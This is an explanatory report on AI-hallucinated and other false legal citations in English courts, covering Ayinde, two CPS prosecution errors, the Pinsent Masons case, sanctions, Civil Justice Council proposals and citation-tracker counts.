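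The barrister continued to deny using AI for her research. On the evening before the new hearing, however, she filed a second witness statement saying that she might have searched on Google or Safari and taken account of AI summaries without realising what they were. The judges received no evidence that the five cases had come from such a search, but their judgment alerted lawyers to the possibility ten months before the CPS prosecutor compiled the written record in LYC's case.

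The barrister also argued that her legal principles were sound and that she had "intended" to cite other, genuine cases. Her side compared the false citations to the wrong label on a tin of the right product. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point", and that her claim to have intended other cases was not credible if taken literally. In October 2026 the CPS prosecutor gave a similar explanation, saying she had meant *R v JTB*. The judges in LYC's case called this "unsatisfactory", but the passages the press has quoted do not compare it with the explanation in *Ayinde*.

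Sharp and Johnson thought the barrister had either deliberately cited non-existent cases or used AI, in which case her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, so they held that there were grounds to consider proceedings against her. They decided not to start any because some of the disputed facts did not suit a summary hearing, and the people who had trained and supervised her might share the blame. She was also very junior, had already faced public criticism, and would have to answer to her regulator.

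The judges added that this leniency was "not a precedent". They referred her to the Bar Standards Board themselves and asked it to consider how she had been supervised as well as her conduct. They also referred the law centre's chief executive, a solicitor, to the SRA because he had not responded adequately to the council's warnings. They cleared the paralegal who had worked on the case.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank and a related company. Al-Haroun did some of his own legal research with public AI tools, legal search engines and other websites, and his solicitor used it without checking the authorities. A judicial assistant went through 45 citations put before the court and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others lacked the passages supposedly quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited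 for.

One of the non-existent decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application. Sharp and Johnson said that a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail. They accepted that the solicitor had not realised the citations were false, and found no basis for contempt proceedings. Although he had apologised, reported himself to the SRA and withdrawn from litigation work, they also referred him to the SRA for a "lamentable failure" to check what he put before the court.

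The judges also said that people who run legal organisations, such as heads of chambers (barristers' shared offices) and managing partners of law firms, had to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure lawyers understood their duties. At future *Hamid* hearings, judges would ask whether they had done so. The judges did not mention the DPP, but their reasoning applies equally to the head of a service that employs its own lawyers.

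Written guidance had not been enough. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, had warned them in January 2024 that using AI in a way that accidentally misled a court would still be "incompetent and grossly negligent". Sharp and Johnson sent their judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society (which represents solicitors) and the Council of the Inns of Court, and invited them to consider urgently what more to do.

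### The court's powers, from criticism to prison

The possible responses range from criticism in a judgment to a criminal investigation. Unless otherwise stated, the examples come from the cases that Sharp and Johnson decided or discussed.

| Response | When a court may use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | A lawyer has fallen short; criticism alone is enough only in exceptional cases | The judgment in *Ayinde* itself |
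| Wasted costs order | A lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently and caused another party unnecessary costs, and an order is just | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre |
| Striking out all or part of a case | The false citations abuse the court's process | An appeal by a struck-off solicitor who cited 25 non-existent cases |
| Referral to a regulator | Usually appropriate when a lawyer puts false citations before a court | The barrister and both solicitors |
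| Contempt proceedings | The person may have known that the material was false, or not honestly believed it | Considered against the barrister, but not started |
| Referral to the police | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime | A barrister jailed for 12 months over a false authority, before AI tools existed |

In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), the struck-off solicitor argued that his false citations should not matter because his underlying points were sound. Mr Justice Fordham was "wholly unpersuaded" and struck out the grounds of appeal. The judges in LYC's case did treat the soundness of the principles as decisive, but they were deciding whether the decision to prosecute was lawful, so their reasoning does not excuse a lawyer who cites a non-existent case for a correct principle.

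Lawyers who face a wasted costs order must have a fair chance to respond. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), a lawyer told the judge that he had not received the papers and did not know about the application against him. The university's solicitors said they had emailed him the papers, but the judge adjourned the hearing and drew the lawyer's attention to *Ayinde* and the seriousness of citing fictitious authorities. Imposing even a small penalty can therefore take a lot of court time.

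Contempt has a much higher threshold. The person must have put false material before the court intending the judge to treat it as genuine, and must have known that it was false or not honestly believed that it was true. A lawyer who copies a citation from a search page and sincerely believes that the case exists is therefore not in contempt, however careless they were. If an opponent reports that the case cannot be found and the lawyer repeats the citation without checking, it is much harder to accept that the lawyer's belief is honest.

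A judge first considers whether someone may have committed contempt, and then whether proceedings are worthwhile. It can be difficult to prove to the criminal standard that someone knew a citation was false. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two people without lawyers relied on a summary of a non-existent case, which they said had come from their "extensive legal network". Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to start proceedings, because he doubted that a judge could be sure they knew the case was false.

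The maximum prison sentence for contempt is two years. The court, a party or one of the government's Law Officers can begin proceedings. The Attorney General is a Law Officer and also superintends the CPS, so it would be awkward to rely on that office for proceedings against a prosecutor. The court's power to begin proceedings itself is therefore more important in a CPS case than in a private one.

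Perverting the course of justice is a more serious crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It requires an intention to interfere with justice. Sharp and Johnson expected referrals to the police to be extremely rare.

Between these extremes, judges have a wide choice of responses. Sharp and Johnson told them to weigh the need to enforce standards, how the false material reached the court, and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. They also told judges to consider any steps taken to limit the damage, the time and money others lost, the effect on the case, and whether a response is proportionate.

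### How judges used the powers in 2026

The explanation mattered most in the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026). The large law firm Pinsent Masons had filed an uncontested application to transfer one insolvency practitioner's cases to another. Judge Mullen asked what power he had to release the outgoing practitioner from liability as a liquidator. The firm replied on 30 March that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules expressly gave him that power, and set out the text.

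Mullen looked up the rule and found nothing of the kind in it. A junior solicitor at the firm had taken the text from an AI system. The system had also produced a warning that the wording might not be exact and advice to spend a few minutes checking it on the government's legislation website. The solicitor seems to have removed the quotation marks without checking the rule, and sent the letter nine minutes after the warning.

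The court asked the firm where the false wording of the rule came from. The junior solicitor used the AI system again to help with the answer, and a supervisor approved the resulting letter. The letter falsely stated that the text was a "summary conclusion" drawn from several parts of the rule and that the firm had not meant it as a quotation. Mullen wrote that he was "astonished" and that the explanation was impossible to accept.

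He ordered the lawyers involved to explain themselves, and the firm disclosed 59 pages of exchanges with the AI system and reported the matter to the SRA. Mullen accepted that the two senior solicitors had believed both letters, so neither could be in contempt. He was less sure about the junior solicitor, because some of the exchanges could look like an attempt to create a cover story. But the solicitor had also typed "we dont want to mislead", and Mullen thought serious carelessness might explain what had happened.

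Contempt proceedings would have needed more evidence and another hearing over an error that had done limited harm. Mullen therefore left the investigation to the SRA and publicly criticised the firm and the two senior solicitors, but did not name the junior solicitor. He wrote that he might have taken no further action if the firm had given the true reason and apologised when he first asked, provided that it covered its clients' costs for the letter.

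The UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) accurately describes the Pinsent Masons case as one of "delegation", but the supervisors were also at fault. The firm had the kind of AI policy that regulators recommend, which warned of invented material and required an appropriately qualified person to check the work. The policy failed because nobody followed it. Two more senior solicitors saw the supposed rule before it reached the court, and neither opened the real one.

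Other judges appear to have criticised false citations without penalising anyone. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises two more High Court cases from The Guardian's reporting. In a dispute between tax lawyers that involved non-existent cases, the judge called the use of AI hallucinations "unacceptable". In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The judge warned that using AI output without checking it is dangerous. The summary mentions no penalty in either case, although one could have followed later.

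### New rules on AI in court documents

The Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts, has been considering whether lawyers need new rules. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* reports that the Council set up a working group in January 2025, under the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, to examine how lawyers use AI to prepare court documents. The Council consulted the public from February 2026 and published the outcome in July.

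Most respondents to the consultation thought lawyers' existing duties were enough. Weightmans, a law firm that took part, called this welcome news for insurers and the firms they employ. Lawyers have an interest in avoiding extra paperwork, so their agreement is weak evidence that the existing duties work well. Their better argument is that citing a non-existent case already breaks a professional rule, and a second rule would not necessarily make anyone check their citations.

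The Civil Justice Council's final report became public in October 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, published the day after the judgment in LYC's case, the report makes 15 recommendations. The Council decided against a general duty on lawyers to declare that they used AI for written arguments or to name the tools. Lawyers should remain responsible for the accuracy of those documents under their existing obligations.

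The Council recommended a new practice direction, a set of official instructions that supplements the court rules. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the direction should bring together the courts' existing approach to checking AI material and explain the existing sanctions for misusing it. The Council also wants the regulators to explore joint guidance and include responsible AI use in professional training. It called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers.

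The main new duties would fall on witnesses. A person giving evidence about facts would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statement. This is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. Expert witnesses could use AI to generate or influence the substance of their evidence, but would have to give enough detail for the court and the other side to test the result. The Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had made clear that uses such as transcription and spell checking would need no declaration. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has since told experts to be open about AI, in line with the Council's proposal.

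The Council was probably right not to rely on declarations from lawyers. If The Guardian is correct about *R v J*, the prosecutor may not have known that she was using AI, and could have honestly declared that she had not. A rule requiring her to open every judgment she cited would have caught the error whatever its source.

However, the proposed practice direction would have covered little of what went wrong at the CPS. The written record in LYC's case was an internal document that was not prepared for a court. The Council deals with civil cases, and the extradition appeal in *Tobosaru* came under the Criminal Procedure Rules. Judicial review is a civil procedure, so the new rules would probably have applied to the prosecutor's witness statement of 15 October, in which she gave evidence about her own actions. She would have had to declare that AI had not shaped the statement's substance,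 but would not necessarily have had to reveal how she found *R v J*.

The Council cannot change the rules itself. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the practice direction, so in the meantime courts must rely on *Ayinde* and the existing professional codes.

### Why the CPS cases ended differently

In *Tobosaru*, Sweeting accepted the CPS's apology. His postscript does not mention *Ayinde*, a costs order or a referral to a regulator. In LYC's case, Rose found no indication in the judgment that the court would take any action. No published account reports that either CPS lawyer was later referred to a regulator. A referral is still possible, because lawyers can report themselves and regulators often investigate for some time before publishing anything.

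The judges did not explain why they went no further, but there are reasonable arguments for restraint. The CPS admitted both errors soon after they came to light. Sweeting accepted that nobody had meant to mislead the court, and the judges in LYC's case are not reported to have found any dishonesty. Neither error changed the result. Holgate and Wall also had little time, since they gave judgment eight days before a child's trial was due to start.

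These arguments did not prevent referrals in *Ayinde*. Al-Haroun's solicitor admitted his error, had not meant to mislead anyone and had already reported himself. The barrister in the Haringey case argued that her citations had made no difference to the outcome, and the council had housed Mr Ayinde before the costs hearing. The High Court still referred both lawyers to their regulators. The solicitor avoided contempt proceedings, a much more serious step, because he honestly believed the citations were genuine.

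The number of false citations may be part of the answer. There were five in the Haringey case and 18 in Al-Haroun's, compared with two in *Tobosaru* and one in LYC's. The barrister in the Haringey case had also obstructed the council's attempts to find out what had happened, and had put non-existent cases before another court. In *Tobosaru*, by contrast, the CPS had reviewed the lawyer's other work and apologised.

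Judges have sometimes shown similar patience with private lawyers. In that other case, a county court judge considered referring the barrister to her regulator but instead accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers. The CPS may therefore have benefited from judges' ordinary willingness to accept apologies rather than from special treatment for the state.

Even so, *Tobosaru* is difficult to reconcile with *Ayinde*. Lawyers acting for the Romanian courts cited two non-existent cases to the High Court in formal documents. Sharp and Johnson thought a referral likely to be appropriate in that situation, and they also asked for an immediate and full explanation. The CPS apologised quickly, but its detailed account in March left out the barrister's warning, an omission it did not correct until June. This was less serious than the mistake by Pinsent Masons, whose second letter tried to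 justify a rule that did not exist. But in both cases the people responsible for correcting the error gave the court a wrong account.

The lack of action is easier to defend in LYC's case, because the prosecutor put the false citation in an internal record that the CPS later had to disclose, not in a document written for a judge. The power to punish lawyers for misleading a court is poorly suited to that situation. Contempt would be especially hard to prove, since nothing published suggests that the prosecutor knew *R v J* did not exist.

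Two judges found the explanation in her witness statement "unsatisfactory", so it can hardly have been the full one that *Ayinde* calls for. The judges could have asked her for a better one after deciding LYC's claim, without delaying his trial. They could also have sent their judgment to her regulator, as Mullen required Pinsent Masons to do within two working days. Either step would have taken little court time.

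### Whether prosecutors should face a stricter standard

Brian Flanagan's comments to The Guardian, as reported by Bot Mutiny, suggest an argument for treating prosecutors more strictly than private lawyers. He said such an error "takes on a different aspect" when the lawyer works for the state, because "the power of the state is immense". A defendant cannot choose a different prosecutor or refuse to take part. Courts also give great weight to prosecutors' judgment when a defendant challenges it, and this deference is easier to justify if prosecutors face real consequences for careless research.

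The CPS also has fewer excuses than some of the people the High Court has already referred to regulators. The barrister in the Haringey case was a trainee who complained of poor supervision and, it was suggested, had no paid legal database. The judges gave the lack of a database marginal weight at most, because she could have searched the National Archives website for free. The law centre was an overstretched charity, and the judges thought this made proper standards even more important for its vulnerable clients. Expecting less of a senior prosecutor in a national public service would be odd.

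Penalties have a limited deterrent effect. Pinsent Masons made its errors almost a year after *Ayinde*, when lawyers had good reason to know about the possible penalties. A penalty for misusing AI also will not deter a lawyer who does not realise that she is using it. Penalties are more likely to work if lawyers associate them with failing to open the cited case, because lawyers can recognise that failure wherever the citation came from.

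Punishing individuals more severely also carries a risk. The prosecutor in LYC's case wrote the false citation in a document that outsiders rarely see. If colleagues in her position expect to lose their careers over an honest mistake, some will be slower to report one. And if poor research habits are common in the CPS, disciplining the two lawyers whose errors happened to be discovered would not change those habits. A large costs order would not help much either, since it would come out of public money.

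Those objections are much weaker against closer scrutiny of the CPS as an organisation. The High Court could have used a *Hamid* hearing to ask what CPS leaders had done since *Ayinde*, how they had tested whether staff followed the advice, and why another non-existent case appeared in a CPS document seven weeks after the CPS assured the court that the risk was low. In *Ayinde*, Sharp and Johnson invited the barrister's chambers to the hearing because her training was in question. Doing the same with the CPS would have put its explanation on the public record before anyone decided whether an individual deserved a penalty.

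A court's public criticism can lead an employer to act, as a Court of Appeal case involving a police officer shows. According to Bot Mutiny, the officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write an emotional statement about the effects of a violent crime, aiming to secure the highest possible sentence. The judges refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in that way. The Guardian reported that the officer had been taken off frontline duty. Published accounts of the two CPS cases mention no similar step, although the CPS could have taken one privately.

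## How often false citations reach the courts

The three non-existent cases that CPS lawyers cited are a small part of the false citations courts have found since chatbots became popular. A barrister, a group of journalists and an academic have each tried to count these errors. Their latest totals range from 25 to more than 2,300, mainly because each counts something different.

### Three counts

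Matthew Lee, the barrister who commented on the copying in *Tobosaru*, collects UK decisions on his website. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) announced on 28 October, the day before the judgment in LYC's case, that his list had reached 100 entries. He had known of two or three UK cases in February 2025, and wrote that he "was proved wrong" in expecting better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

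The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other problems involving AI tools. The Bureau gave its results to The Guardian, which reported them on 26 November. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises the newspaper's report.

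Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, runs the largest of the three collections. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. The collection had 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In April 2026 it had 1,352.

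| | Lee | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Charlotin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | At least 25 | 2,334 |
| Area | United Kingdom | England and Wales | Worldwide |
| Period | All years | 2026 only | All years |
| What counts | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations | Undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools | Decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, with some exceptions |

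### Why the totals differ

Much of the gap between the two British figures arises because Lee includes Scottish cases and cases from before 2026. He also includes tribunals, which decide disputes in specialist fields such as employment, tax and immigration. Only 26 of his 100 entries come from the High Court, the Court of Appeal, the County Court and the Family Court. That number is close to the Bureau's 25, but this may be a coincidence because it is unclear whether the Bureau also searched tribunal decisions.

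The collectors also require different amounts of proof that AI was involved. Charlotin does not try to record every false citation. He leaves out mere allegations, though he makes some exceptions when AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Tobosaru* meets his rule because the CPS accepted that its citations probably came from AI. LYC's case fits less well because the judgment does not mention AI. Both would fit Lee's list, which includes false citations of uncertain origin. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly.

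Even under Charlotin's stricter rule, the evidence of AI use is often indirect. For 50 consecutive decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, his database lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 38 and names a product in only four. One of the four is *Choksi v IPS*, a High Court case in which a lawyer relied on two non-existent cases, and the tool listed is Google's AI Overviews. The Guardian's explanation of *R v J* has a recent parallel in the same court, but that does not prove it right.

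People who compile lists of false citations can easily claim more than the evidence supports. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two non-existent cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the citations got there, but she denied using generative AI to write that part. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nonetheless listed generative AI as the system responsible.

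Some of the cases in these totals contain no false citation to a court decision. The Bureau's examples include the Pinsent Masons letters, where AI invented the text of a rule, and the police officer's use of Copilot, where nobody cited any law. The number of Bureau cases with non-existent judgments must therefore be lower than its total, but the published summary does not give that number.

Differences in dating cause smaller discrepancies between counts. The AI Incident Database, a public register that relies on news reports, dates *Tobosaru* (*Incident 1603*) to 3 June 2025, when the CPS prepared its grounds of opposition. A count by date of judgment would put the same error in 2026. Lee's total also includes research entries, which do not always correspond to separate judgments.

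### Which courts and which people

Lee has provisionally sorted his 100 entries by court:

| Court or tribunal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24 |
| First-tier Tribunal | 21 |
| High Court | 17 |
| Upper Tribunal | 16 |
| Intellectual Property Office, including appeals | 7 |
| County Court | 5 |
| Family Court | 3 |
| Sheriff Appeal Court (Scotland) | 2 |
| Five other courts and tribunals | 1 each |

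Tribunals dominate the list, partly because many people appear in them without a lawyer and partly because researchers can read more of their judgments. Employment tribunals routinely publish judgments online, but most County Court rulings are never published.

The criminal courts barely appear in Lee's breakdown, which has one entry from the Court of Appeal and none from the Crown Court, the magistrates' courts or the youth courts. This is weak evidence of how carefully criminal lawyers check their research. Juries do not give reasons and magistrates seldom publish theirs, so a false citation in an ordinary criminal trial would probably leave no written record. Both of the CPS's known errors came to light in the High Court, which publishes its reasoning.

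Lee classes 64% of the entries as involving people without lawyers, a category that includes unrepresented companies and lawyers who represented themselves. Another 18% involve lawyers or law firm teams, and the remaining 18% are mixed or unclear, for example because an adviser of uncertain status prepared the document. Of the 50 decisions from Charlotin's database, 29 involved people representing themselves, 19 involved lawyers, one involved an expert witness and one involved a judge. The lawyers' share may be higher there because 34 of the 50 decisions come from the United States, where the mix of courts is different, and because Charlotin has no large "unclear" group.

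These shares do not show that a self-represented person is more likely than a lawyer to cite a non-existent case. That comparison would require knowing how many documents each group files and how many of those cite any cases. Lee says his figures do not establish comparative rates. Lawyers are probably more reliable on average, given their training and access to databases, but the trackers cannot show by how much.

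False citations take up judges' time whoever submits them. Brett Dixon, the president of the Law Society, told The Guardian that a judge who once received three pages from a lawyer may now get "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI". Checking the citations in a document of that length takes much longer, and a self-represented opponent may be unable to help.

### What the counts cannot show

Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, estimates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been roughly one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases since January 2023. It divides the about 40 million cases filed in that period by the 955 or so US cases that were in Charlotin's database at the time.

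That figure is a poor guide to the risk in a document that relies on case law. Many lawsuits end before anyone files a legal argument, and including them makes the problem look rarer. The calculation also starts in 2023, although Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90% of the 712 decisions in the database by late December 2025 dated from 2025. Clio acknowledges that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only those that someone caught.

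The High Court in London had numbered about 2,780 judgments in 2026 by 29 October. Lee's 17 High Court entries equal roughly 0.6% of that total, but some of them date from earlier years, so the real share is lower. This figure counts only judgments in which somebody noticed and recorded a problem. It leaves out documents in cases that settled and false citations that a judge had no need to look up.

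Courts miss some errors even when the judge is already suspicious. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case from January 2026, the court gave a warning without establishing whether the plaintiff's brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin reports that his own citation checker later found at least two. *R v J* was even harder to find, since no search of court judgments could have found it before October 2026.

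Growing attention from judges and opponents also makes the totals hard to interpret. Once lawyers know that AI invents cases, they look up unfamiliar citations more often, and courts that used to ignore a reference they could not find may now write several paragraphs about it. The count can then rise even if errors do not. It could also fall if judges come to treat false citations as routine and stop mentioning them.

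Lee had counted 38 UK cases by early 2026, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations (AI or otherwise)*. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), dated 3 September, doubled that number, and he added 24 more cases in the next eight weeks. But he numbers cases in the order he finds them, so the autumn increase could reflect more research rather than more errors.

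Charlotin's figures appear to show a decline during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes most of the fall to better AI models and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

Some of this decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026, but the database contained only 712 at the end of December 2025. He therefore seems to have found more than 200 older decisions months late. The count for the third quarter of 2026 would need to rise by less than 25% to match the first quarter's. Better models could plausibly explain a real fall, though Liu and colleagues did not find steady improvement in their tests of ChatGPT.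 The figures for early 2027 should make the trend clearer.

### Police officers, judges and foreign prosecutors

None of the published breakdowns gives a total for public bodies. Charlotin labels prosecutors and judges separately in his database, but cases involving them are rare. In October 2025, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, used his data to study 114 US cases involving lawyers and found no prosecutors among them. A few months later, the ABA Journal reported that the database had only one case involving prosecutors from any country, and that case was from Israel.

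Two errors in a year therefore make the CPS unusual among the prosecution services whose mistakes have become public, but they do not show that it is unusually careless. The CPS is a very large national organisation, and its lawyers appear in a court that publishes its judgments. A smaller or less closely watched service could make the same mistakes more often without anyone noticing.

The police officer used AI at an earlier stage of a prosecution. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting serious injury, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of criminal damage. Dolan and Hill explain that the officer gave Copilot a transcript of the victim's interview and told it to write a statement that would meet the "higher harm category for sentencing", quoting the sentencing guideline in the request. The prosecution then relied on the statement in court.

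The sentencing judge recognised the style and used only a few facts that the victim had mentioned in her interview, including that Gibson had worn a balaclava. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that the statement had not increased his 44-month sentence. It called the officer's conduct "deplorable", and the officer is now under investigation over this and other cases. CPS prosecutors can check a citation by looking up the judgment, but to discover that a victim's statement is not in her own words, they have to compare it with the original interview or speak to her.

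Judges have made similar mistakes. Charlotin lists a January 2026 decision of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, about a judge who had relied on four non-existent cases. In November 2025 the Supreme Court of Colombia quashed a judge's order that contained false quotations from case law. Like the CPS prosecutor, these judges used the false material in making official decisions. The Colombian result was harsher than that in LYC's case, but courts have more reason to insist on genuine sources in a judge's published reasons, which are supposed to justify the order to the parties, than in an internal record.

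The closest foreign parallel is in Nevada County, California. In August 2025 the non-profit Civil Rights Corps challenged the detention of Kyle Kjoller, who was facing firearms charges. The district attorney, the county's chief prosecutor, filed a response citing eight cases, three of which did not exist, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. The office blamed "scrivener's errors" (clerical slips), much as the CPS prosecutor claimed that she had meant to cite *R v JTB*.

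Kjoller's lawyers soon noticed similar references in a brief by another prosecutor in the office. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, which gives the defence's account, says they eventually found serious citation errors in three further cases. The district attorney admitted that AI had caused the errors in one case but blamed human error for the others.

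At first, the California courts were as lenient as the English ones. Kjoller's lawyers asked for sanctions, including $23,000 for the time they spent uncovering the errors. The Third District Court of Appeal refused twice but ordered a new bail hearing. Kjoller was convicted at trial. A group of 22 legal and technology scholars then told the state Supreme Court that prosecutors' misuse of AI could lead to wrongful convictions.

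In January 2026 the California Supreme Court ordered the appeal court to reconsider. The case was the first of its kind to reach the state's highest court, according to the Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026). GovTech, a news site about technology in government, reported that the district attorney's office had to explain on the record why it should not face sanctions. In August the appeal court appointed a judge to investigate the errors and consider whether to sanction the district attorney, according to CalMatters' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026).

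The Nevada County errors were more serious than the CPS's in some respects. One local office made errors in four criminal cases within a few months, and at least one of its false citations supported keeping a man in custody. But California's approach of examining several errors together would suit the CPS too, because a judge can then find out whether they have a common cause, such as a lack of training or heavy workloads. In England, different judges dealt with the CPS's two errors separately.
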